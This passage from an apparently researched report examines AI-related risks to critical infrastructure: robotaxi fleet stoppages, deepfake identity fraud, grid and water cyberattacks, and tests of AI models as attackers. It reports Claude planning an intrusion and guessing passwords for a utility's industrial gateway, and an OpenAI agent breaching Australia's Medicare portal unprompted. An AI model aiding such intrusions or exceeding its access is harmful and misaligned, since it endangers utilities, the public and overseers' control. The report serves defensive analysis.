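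The interference also affects aircraft safety systems. A false position can make the terrain warning system sound a "pull up" alert over flat ground or fail to warn of a nearby mountain. In IATA's analysis of about 370,000 flights, receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover.

Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, and IATA credits backup systems with keeping flights safe despite GPS interference. The accident rate is a crude test of that claim, because most accidents have nothing to do with navigation and the rate leaves out small aircraft. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night, after a military jamming exercise had disabled its GPS. This sequence of events does not establish that the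 jamming caused the crash, but it is a reason not to treat the airlines' record as proof that interference is harmless.

Careen, IATA's head of operations, safety and security, argues in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* for keeping ground beacons until something equally robust can replace them. This older equipment is valuable as a fallback because it fails for different reasons from GPS.

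Interference with satellite navigation also affects ships. Ships broadcast their satellite positions to one another, so analysts can look for vessels that appear to jump across the map or sail over land. The maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships in and around the Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. This method misses ships with their transmitters switched off and small errors that look like ordinary movement. Officers can still check the position against radar, a depth sounder and the view from the bridge.

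### Without a pilot

The airline figures do not cover uncrewed vehicles. Software on these vehicles can handle jamming more easily than spoofing, because a receiver that has no position can trigger a fallback. A spoofed receiver keeps supplying false positions, and the software will follow them unless its developers programmed it to check them against another sensor.

Inertial sensors can provide a check on GPS position for a while. A constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at² after time t. With a cheap sensor that has an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, a drone's position estimate would be off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. An airliner carries much better sensors. A driverless taxi can also match its lidar scan against a stored map, so it may need GPS less than a drone does over open water.

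Software may detect a mismatch faster than a tired pilot would, but it is worse at improvising. A pilot can ask a controller for help or decide that a valley looks wrong, while an uncrewed vehicle has only the fallbacks its developers gave it. If every drone in a district responds to jamming by landing, one transmitter brings them all down. Driverless taxis have already had a similar problem when many of them took the same precaution at once.

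### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo suspended its service that evening after many of them stopped in the road. Rides resumed a day later.

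A blackout in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's driverless cars without any attacker being involved. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests rose so steeply that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told city supervisors that the cars coped at first but that the trouble grew as the blackout lasted into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

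Such a queue can form suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another five minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo has not published the real ones for that evening.

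*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had a fleet of about 1,000, so the number makes more sense as a count of stoppages, some of them by the same car. There was about one stoppage for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere, behind other traffic.

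People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

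A fault in the electricity supply disabled the traffic signals, the dark signals overloaded a taxi company's remote staff, and the stalled taxis held up the response to the electrical fault. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which the cars need to reach the remote staff. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out in a post for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

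The immediate cause was a cautious procedure that Waymo had adopted when its fleet was smaller, combined with too few people to answer the cars' requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. A rule-based vehicle following the same procedure would also have had to wait for an answer, so this should not be counted as a failure of a learned model.

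Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many vehicles it had per remote worker. In January, it had not told state regulators how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Waymo has since changed its software so that it can notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, and cars at dark signals don't need help. This should remove the bottleneck, but it also creates a message that every car acts on, so Waymo has to make sure that nobody else can send one.

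### Wuhan and later stoppages

In a second mass stoppage, on the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). The local fleet had more than 1,000 vehicles in late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026), so perhaps a tenth of it stopped. Police reported no injuries, but there were minor collisions and some passengers were stranded on an expressway.

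凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan lost contact with the company's cloud computers and stopped where they were, as their "minimal risk" procedure required. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. Officials have not confirmed this account. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had not published the cause or explained what it had fixed as of September.

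If the commentary is right, the fallback of stopping caused the damage. Stopping is sensible for a single car on a quiet street, but not for dozens of cars on a ring road at night. A draft national standard completed in June would require a vehicle's on-board system to handle a lost connection instead of leaving the problem to remote staff.

After the stoppage, Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan for about four months and then returned to a few suburban districts. China also stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

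Smaller stoppages have followed in San Francisco. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a firework display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 am after cars stalled on flooded streets. The Machine Record says the company had tracked the storm and had already reduced its fleet. Five days later, Waymo announced another pause before the next storms arrived.

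Withdrawing the cars early is a workable fallback when bad weather is forecast. Substation fires and attacks can come without warning, so the cars also need a way to get off the road after one starts, perhaps without a connection.

These cases come from news reports, a city hearing and an incident registry, which are more likely to record a blocked junction in central San Francisco than a two-minute stop in a suburb, so we cannot use them to calculate a rate of stoppages per mile. They do show that a single trigger can stop a large part of a fleet within hours, which had previously been argued from the systems' design, based on their shared software and suppliers.

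### Fake faces in live identity checks

With a stalled taxi, at least, everyone can see that something has gone wrong. An identity service sees only the fakes it catches. If it catches D fakes and its detector misses a share m of them, the true number is

D / (1 − m)

A digital identity service that caught 1,000 injected videos last month received about 1,050 if its detector missed 5 per cent of them, but 2,000 if it missed half. The service's operators do not know the miss rate for fakes they have never seen. If the monthly count of caught videos doubles, the cause may be more attacks or a better detector.

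False alarms inflate the count. In the earlier example of 10 million checks a year, only about 9 per cent of the people flagged were attackers, so a company that published every flag as an attack would overstate the number of attacks more than elevenfold. One fraudster who tries 50 times may also be counted as 50 attacks.

Police counts are smaller but come from investigated cases. In a 2023 case, Hong Kong police found that a group had used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. Police also found that the group had used deepfakes at least 20 times to trick facial recognition, which is a learned model. These figures cover only one group that was caught, so they don't show how often identity checks fail in general.

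In the United States, banks must report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In November 2024, the network warned that reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023. Banks can only report deepfakes that someone noticed, and the reports cover suspected as well as proven fraud.

Companies that sell identity checks publish more dramatic numbers. One of them, Entrust, reported a deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024, or about 105,000 in the year. That would be roughly 1 in 1,000 checks if there were 100 million checks that year, and 1 in 10,000 if there were a billion. The interval between attempts also shrinks as the company gains customers, even if the risk to each customer stays the same. Such figures are good evidence that attempts are routine, but they don't reliably show how fast the danger is growing.

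### Grid and solar equipment on the open internet

Researchers also count industrial equipment that answers requests from the public internet. This measures opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, since a device can be reachable for years without anyone attacking it. In 2025 the security company Forescout, which sells protection for such equipment, reported about 35,000 solar devices from 42 manufacturers that were reachable from the internet.

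The number of exposed devices is hard to interpret without knowing how much generating capacity they control. If each device served a 5-kilowatt home system, together they would control 175 megawatts, about as much as a small power station. If each served a 1-megawatt solar farm, the total would be 35,000 megawatts. The real mix lies somewhere between, and many exposed devices can only monitor output, not change it. A more useful measurement would compare the capacity connected to exposed devices with total solar capacity in the same countries, and report the share of those devices that accept commands.

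Scans can overcount because some of the devices that respond are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They also undercount because they miss many home solar systems, which connect outwards to a manufacturer's cloud service and don't respond to unsolicited requests. An attacker who broke into that service could still reach every system connected to it. Xia gave the attacker this route in the simulated test of grid agents.

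Almost everything such a scan can find is conventional equipment, such as controllers, gateways and data loggers. A forecasting model inside a control room will not appear, even if it depends on readings from exposed devices. Exposure counts therefore mainly measure the old equipment around a learned model, where an intruder may need only a password to change a reading or switch off an inverter.

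## Recorded attacks, and what AI adds to the attacker

In several attacks on power and water systems that investigators have described in detail, the intruders targeted ordinary industrial computers and usually reached them with a weak or stolen password. Since late 2025, some intruders have also used language models to write their tools and choose targets. Digital identity services are different because fooling a machine-learning model can be most of a fraudster's task.

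### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had entered the companies' office networks through emails with malicious attachments and had stolen staff passwords for remote access. On the day of the attack, they took over the control screens and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Crews drove out to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

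A second attack, on 17 December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malware sent commands straight to the equipment in a transmission substation, using standard industrial protocols. Its creators also tried to disable protective relays, which could have exposed equipment to damage when crews restored power, but they failed. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both.

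Neither attack involved a learned model. The breakers opened because the commands were valid.

### Wind farms and heat plants in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They demanded no ransom. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, likens the attacks to arson.

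Every farm had a remote-access gateway that anyone on the internet could reach and that required only a password. Many of the devices behind these gateways still had their default passwords. The intruders used this access to damage the units that carry readings and commands between a farm's substation and the local distribution company. The companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

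CERT Polska concludes that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. A senior minister had said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's conclusion if the minister meant a failure of the national grid. The large plant, however, supplies heat to roughly half a million customers.

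In two cases, the intruders also shut down protective relays and left staff unable to restart them. Although the farms' output was uninterrupted, a short circuit at one of those sites could have damaged equipment unless a backup relay acted, because a relay that is shut down cannot disconnect a faulty line.

At the large heat plant, investigators found signs of an intruder from March 2025 onwards, though they could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. On 29 December, the intruders launched a program to destroy data across the plant's network. Security software detected it altering decoy files and halted the damage on more than 100 machines.

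The intruders used a different destructive script at the manufacturing company, and CERT Polska believes that a language model probably wrote most of it. The code was poor. One function, which contained nonsensical comments, overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but it ran more slowly than overwriting the whole file. The script's lack of distinctive features did benefit the attackers, because CERT Polska could not use it to help identify them.

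### The heat plant that blamed a contractor

At about 7 am on the same day, the steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at a smaller Polish heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and decided to treat the stoppage as a possible cyberattack.

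The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders from a wind farm to a private mobile data network that a distribution company used to communicate with its sites. The network let any connected device contact any other, although the industry generally treats such networks as secure because they are separate from the public internet. One connected device was a controller at the heat plant with a default password. The intruders used it to enter the plant's OT network, studied the equipment for about a week, then stopped the PLCs and locked staff out with new passwords.

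Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups while the intruders were still active in the network. No customers lost heat or electricity. But the resets erased the PLCs' logs, and the intruders destroyed more evidence as they left. Investigators could reconstruct the intruders' route partly because one router ran old software that kept its event log through a factory reset.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports the first known use of a private mobile network to break into an operational technology (OT) network in a real attack. The insecure configuration involved was common in Poland, and CERT Polska believes it is widespread in other countries.

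In July 2026, Britain and the European Union blamed the Polish attacks on Centre 16, the signals intelligence arm of Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The Scottish politics magazine Holyrood lists Static Tundra as another name for Centre 16. That fits CERT Polska's January finding that the intruders' servers overlapped with Static Tundra's. CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller heat plant.

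All the equipment that CERT Polska describes ran conventional programs, but an attack like this could also affect a learned model. Any forecast that relied on live readings from the farms would have lost them, much as the simulated detector of failed power lines lost its data when researchers blocked a cluster of nodes.

### An intruder's AI assistant in Monterrey

In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The break-in was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations in which the intruder used two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine those from the utility.

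Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how GPT turned stolen data into structured reports in Spanish, while Claude planned much of the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when they failed. Claude's main script grew to 17,000 lines. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, which came from public sources, but estimates that Claude cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours.

The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that linked it to the industrial systems and recommended the server as a priority target. The server's login page required a single password. Claude researched the product's documentation, compiled likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Every guess failed, and the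 intruder went back to stealing data.

Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached any control system, so nothing failed physically. A password that Claude could not guess was enough to stop this attempt. Even so, the case weakens utilities' long-standing, reassuring assumption that an ordinary data thief would not recognise an industrial gateway or know what to do with one.

The evidence comes from the intruder's own files, including more than 350 items that Dragos examined. The files are unusually good evidence of what the AI systems did, but they describe a single, unidentified intruder. Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends in response, but it also cautions against exaggeration. It writes that it has not seen AI attack industrial systems on its own or supply new industrial techniques.

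### Water systems in the United States and a British generator

In late July 2026, a cyberattack affected technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Within days, at least a dozen states had reported similar attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. These attacks are relevant to power grids because water utilities use the same makes of PLC as power companies.

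The physical effects were real but limited. Some utilities switched to manual operation and told customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). The attackers affected water pressure in some towns, and the boil-water notices were precautionary (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). The attackers mainly targeted PLCs, and the US government first advised disconnecting systems that anyone could reach from the internet.

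Officials suspected Iran early on, but the public evidence is thin. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without presenting direct evidence that it was responsible. In mid-August, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) called the attacks Iranian and "months in the making". Two days later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the Iran-linked groups as suspects.

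A British power plant also went offline for four days in July 2026. The public learned of it in August, when The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers were the suspected cause. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, then confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The outage had no noticeable effect on the national power supply.

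The type of plant and the devices the attackers reached are not public. An industrial security specialist told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Too little has been published to tell whether the four days reflect equipment damage, a careful inspection or a staff shortage, or whether the plant used any machine-learning model.

### Scripts for industrial controllers

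On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, warned of an "active threat" to a widely used family of Siemens PLCs. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who search the internet for poorly protected controllers. They use AI to write scripts that can read and change the controllers' data, and disguise the scripts as monitoring tools. The most frequent targets include manufacturers, energy companies and water utilities.

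The agencies consider the activity reconnaissance and preparation, so the advisory is not evidence that an AI-written script has damaged a plant. They do not name the attackers. A connection to the water attacks is plausible, because the warning came within weeks of them and concerns a type of device that those attackers had also targeted. But nobody has shown publicly that AI-written scripts caused the pressure changes in American towns.

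The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to write a working attack script. The experts Sabin interviewed broadly agreed, but added that the underlying method of attack has not changed. An attacker might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals, but a language model can now supply much of that knowledge from public documents and software libraries.

If so, the greatest danger is to small sites, which skilled attackers might once have ignored. Some do not know they are exposed. Brian Proctor, an industrial security executive, says in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) that outside suppliers often connect a controller to the internet without the owner realising it.

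### Fraud against face checks

The Shanghai tax fraud, which Chinese state media reported in 2021, is an example of an attack on a learned component. Two people bought high-resolution photographs and personal details on the black market, then used software to make the faces in the photographs appear to blink, nod and open their mouths. They used modified phones to bypass the camera and feed the resulting videos into a government face check.

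They used the stolen identities to register shell companies and issue false tax invoices with a total face value of about 500 million yuan ($76 million). Buyers typically pay only a fraction of an invoice's face value, so this total is not what the thieves earned or what the state lost.

The service relied on the phone to send live pictures, a conventional security flaw, and its machine-learned checks accepted an animated photograph as a living person. If the service had detected the modified phones, the quality of its face models would have mattered much less. But the fraudsters still had to get past those models, whereas the intruders in Poland needed only passwords.

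| Incident | General weakness | Physical or practical effect | Learned model attacked? | AI used by the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Stolen passwords for remote access | Power cut of up to about six hours | No | No |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Equipment that accepted any valid command | Power cut of about an hour | No | No |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Internet-facing gateways and default passwords | Loss of remote control; generation continued | No | Not reported |
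| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Remote access with a password alone | Security software blocked the attack | No | Not reported |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Open private network and a default password | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | No | Not reported |
| Monterrey, 2026 | Flaws in the office network | None; the intruder stole data | No | Yes, extensively |
| US water systems, 2026 | Exposed PLCs | Pressure changes, boil-water notices, manual operation | Not reported | Not established |
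| British generator, 2026 | Not published | Four days offline | Not published | Not published |
| Shanghai tax service, reported 2021 | Face check that trusted the phone's video | False invoices worth about 500 million yuan | Yes | Yes, to animate faces |

Attempts to fool learned models appear to be routine in digital identity services, judging by the Hong Kong police case, the warnings from US banks and the identity companies' own counts. None of these sources gives a reliable success rate.

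The economics help to explain this. An attempt is worthwhile for a fraudster if

pg > c

where p is the chance of success, g the gain and c the cost of trying. If an attempt costs $5 and a fraudulent account is worth $200, a success rate above 2.5 per cent is enough. The fraudster needs only a phone, can try again with another stolen identity, and learns within minutes whether a fake has worked. Someone who wants to distort a grid operator's forecast usually has to gain access to its data first, may wait until the next day to see any effect, and has no obvious way to make money from it, except perhaps by trading on electricity prices.

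Fraud is also easier to notice than a manipulated forecast. A bank notices an unpaid loan, and a taxpayer may receive a letter about a company they never founded. Part of the difference between the sectors may therefore come from how many attacks are detected.

### Tests of AI as an attacker

Incidents show what attackers have done with the AI systems they had at the time, while tests on realistic targets can show what newer systems are capable of.

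The security company Frenos, which Proctor runs, tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The models received information about a target and had to work out the steps to a given goal. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of them produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered among the most capable available, succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent.

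The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans. If Frenos divided them about equally, each model had around 250, and the margin of error on a 90 per cent success rate would be about 4 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between the groups. Refusals might explain it, because a model with stricter safeguards would score badly without being less capable.

A more serious problem is that Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. It also sells security testing to industrial companies, which gives it an interest in alarming results. Even a sensible plan can fail in an actual attack, as the Monterrey intruder's plan for the gateway did at the login page. However, Frenos used a fairly simple set-up and expects that better tools would have improved the scores.

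The strongest foreign open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts, well below 90 per cent. But Anthropic or OpenAI can block a customer who behaves suspiciously, while nobody can withdraw a model that an attacker runs on their own computer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks as well as plan them. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, far less than a professional team would charge for such work.

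Models improved quickly over the year. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the hardest network. Dragos's view that AI adds no new industrial techniques may already be out of date, because Dragos based it on the models that intruders were using in early 2026.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real utility might notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines. The result is also stronger evidence about attacks on company networks than about attacks on turbines. An intruder who takes over a utility's office network still has to cross into the OT network and understand the physical process well enough to disrupt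 it, although the attack on the second Polish heat plant showed that stopping a turbine can be as simple as stopping its controller.

These tests concern the attacker's tools, and they suggest that conventional automation is no safer than learned systems. A model that can find unknown flaws in ordinary software threatens a utility's remote-access gateway whether or not the systems behind the gateway use a neural network.

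### Cryptography and an agent without an attacker

AI may also weaken cryptography, which all three sectors rely on for defence. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, reports that the companies' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected.

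The consequences for infrastructure depend on which algorithms the models weakened. Digital signatures protect passport chips, software updates for vehicles and some commands to grid equipment. If an attacker could forge one, the fixed rule that checks it would accept the forgery every time. Replacing a weakened algorithm would be slow, because many passports are valid for ten years and substation equipment can stay in service for decades.

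An AI agent can also breach a system when nobody intends an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without a hostile operator directing it. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

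A threat model that starts from what an attacker wants would have missed this breach, because the portal's owners could not have predicted it by asking who stood to gain. They still needed the same protection as they would against an attacker seeking gain.

### What missing reports can show

None of the attacks on energy and water systems described here is known to have involved poisoning a learned model or altering its inputs. This suggests that such attacks are rare or impractical only to the extent that someone would be likely to recognise one and report it publicly.

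Suppose attackers have manipulated grid models N times. Each time, there is a probability d that the operator recognises the attack, and a probability q that a recognised attack becomes public. If the cases are independent, the chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − dq)ᴺ

If operators recognised every attack and half of the cases became public, the chance of hearing about none of five attacks would be only 3 per cent. If operators recognised one attack in five and a quarter of those became public, only one attack in 20 would become public on average. The chance of hearing about none of 58 attacks would then be about 5 per cent. These recognition and publication rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

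There are good reasons to think d is low. When the smaller Polish heat plant lost its turbine, staff still blamed a contractor. A manipulated forecast would be much harder to recognise among ordinary forecasting errors. Proving manipulation would require the original inputs and the exact version of the model in use. Staff might destroy that evidence by restoring an earlier version or retraining the model to fix the problem, just as the plant's staff erased their logs by resetting the PLCs.

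Disclosure is uneven too. In a lecture reported by Holyrood, the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and had linked about three-quarters of them to hostile states. The four-day shutdown of the British generator became public only because a newspaper found out.

Reporting duties do not fill the gap. CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record contrasts this with the narrower requirements of NIS2, the European Union's cyber security law. An operator that noticed its wind forecasts had been slightly worse than usual for a month would probably not have to report this.

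The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against large attacks than against small ones. A blackout that affects millions of people leads to an inquiry, as in Spain and Portugal, and the engineers who conduct it examine the control systems closely. A security company that could prove the first manipulation of a grid model would also have a strong commercial reason to publish it. Attackers are therefore unlikely to have caused several major blackouts by manipulating grid models without anyone finding out. Smaller attacks, such as making an operator buy too much reserve or shifting a price forecast for profit, could more easily have gone unnoticed.

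A lack of such attacks would not prove that the models are hard to fool. Attackers tend to choose the easiest route, and in Poland a default password gave them direct control of the equipment. Most machine-learning models in control rooms only advise, so manipulating one would have achieved less. Attackers could have more reason to target the models if operators secure their old equipment and give the models more authority.

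## What surveys and official risk assessments find

Incident reports contain little information about attacks on learned models, so utilities and governments also rely on expert judgement. Researchers at a US national laboratory have rated what such attacks could do to an electricity company. Federal agencies have assessed the risks of AI in each critical infrastructure sector, and security organisations regularly survey people who run or protect industrial sites. These sources provide more information about the harm an attack could do than about its likelihood.

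### Rating the consequences of an attack

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory describe an AI application by three attributes: availability (the share of time it works), accuracy and speed. They then ask how a failure of each would affect the grid. If a tool that locates faults on power lines stopped working, staff could probably do its job by hand. Losing the system that manages outages would be worse, because customers would wait longer for power. An inaccurate fault location might send a crew to dig in the wrong place. Unlike planning software, software that detects a fallen line in time to prevent a wildfire cannot tolerate delay.

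The researchers applied this thinking to 11 uses of AI and 10 kinds of attack, including data poisoning, altered inputs and model theft. They took the attacks from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses. They described what might happen in each of the 110 combinations and rated it on a colour scale from green to red. Their nine criteria include the size and length of a power cut, danger to life, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff could still understand what the system was doing.

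Predictive maintenance, in which a model estimates when equipment will need repair, received the lowest rating, green. An attacker who fed the model false temperature or vibration readings could cause the utility to service a machine too early or miss a repair. Autonomous grid control received the highest rating, red, because false readings of frequency or phase angle could cause the software to split the grid or reconnect a line when it should not. The attacker alters a model's inputs in both cases, and the ratings differ because of what each model controls, not because one is easier to fool.

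These are expert judgements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that a use they rate as moderate could be high-risk at another utility. Individual entries also need some caution, since the row for cybersecurity operations describes false thermostat data, which seems to belong in the row on managing customers' demand. The ten attacks do not include prompt injection, although the researchers mention it as a key risk, so a utility with a language-model tool like California's outage assistant would have to add a column for it.

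The ratings also leave out probability. In its simplest form, the expected yearly loss from an attack is

R = p × L

where p is the chance of a successful attack in a year and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose an attack on a maintenance model would cost $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, while an attack on autonomous control would cost $100 million and has a 0.05 per cent chance. The expected losses are $100,000 and $50,000, which reverses the ranking. A utility might still worry more about the control software, since a single loss of $100 million could bankrupt it. But it cannot make that choice sensibly from the consequences alone.

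### The cost of going without AI

Stewart and colleagues also rated what a utility risks by not adopting AI. The table compares three uses that appear in both analyses.

| Use | Consequence if the AI fails or an attacker corrupts it | Consequence of going without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on power lines | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

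The case for adopting AI is strongest for fault detection. Staff who search by hand may fall behind when a storm damages many lines at once, and an undetected fallen line can injure people or start a fire. The case for autonomous control depends more on future conditions. Stewart and colleagues expect grids to become too complex for people to manage every trade-off in real time, but they rate the consequence of doing without autonomous control as only moderate.

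The two columns use slightly different scales, so small differences between them mean little. The ratings also don't always match the descriptions. Going without predictive maintenance is rated "low", yet its description warns of catastrophic equipment failures and costly replacements.

Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study that found grid operators may make misaligned decisions if some have AI assistance and others do not. They also note that many small utilities have moved quickly to cloud services, and probably to AI, because regulators watch them less closely than large ones. These utilities have the least capacity to test what they buy.

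Grid operators have so far used AI mostly for work other than real-time control. In the International Energy Agency survey that CSIS cites, 70 per cent used it for asset management and planning, 54 per cent for developing the grid and 23 per cent in daily operations. Asset management includes the kind of maintenance forecasting that received the green rating.

### Federal assessments without probabilities

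In October 2023, an executive order gave nine US federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the sectors they oversee. They produced 17 assessments, covering all 16 critical infrastructure sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked each for six activities it considers essential to a risk assessment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that none of the 17 completed all six. The table gives GAO's counts.

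| Activity | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The main omission was likelihood. Only one of the 17 assessments estimated it, and none combined it with impact to give a level of risk. Without that step, an agency can list sensible precautions but has no basis for deciding which to fund first. GAO does not identify the sectors behind particular results, but because no assessment gave a level of risk, those for energy and transport must have lacked one too. Digital identity is not a separate sector in this scheme.

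The agencies blamed the short deadline and how quickly uses of AI were changing. The template they received from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also did not include likelihood. Officials at CISA, which is part of DHS, added that there was little historical data. Even without that data, an agency could at least give a range for likelihood and explain its assumptions.

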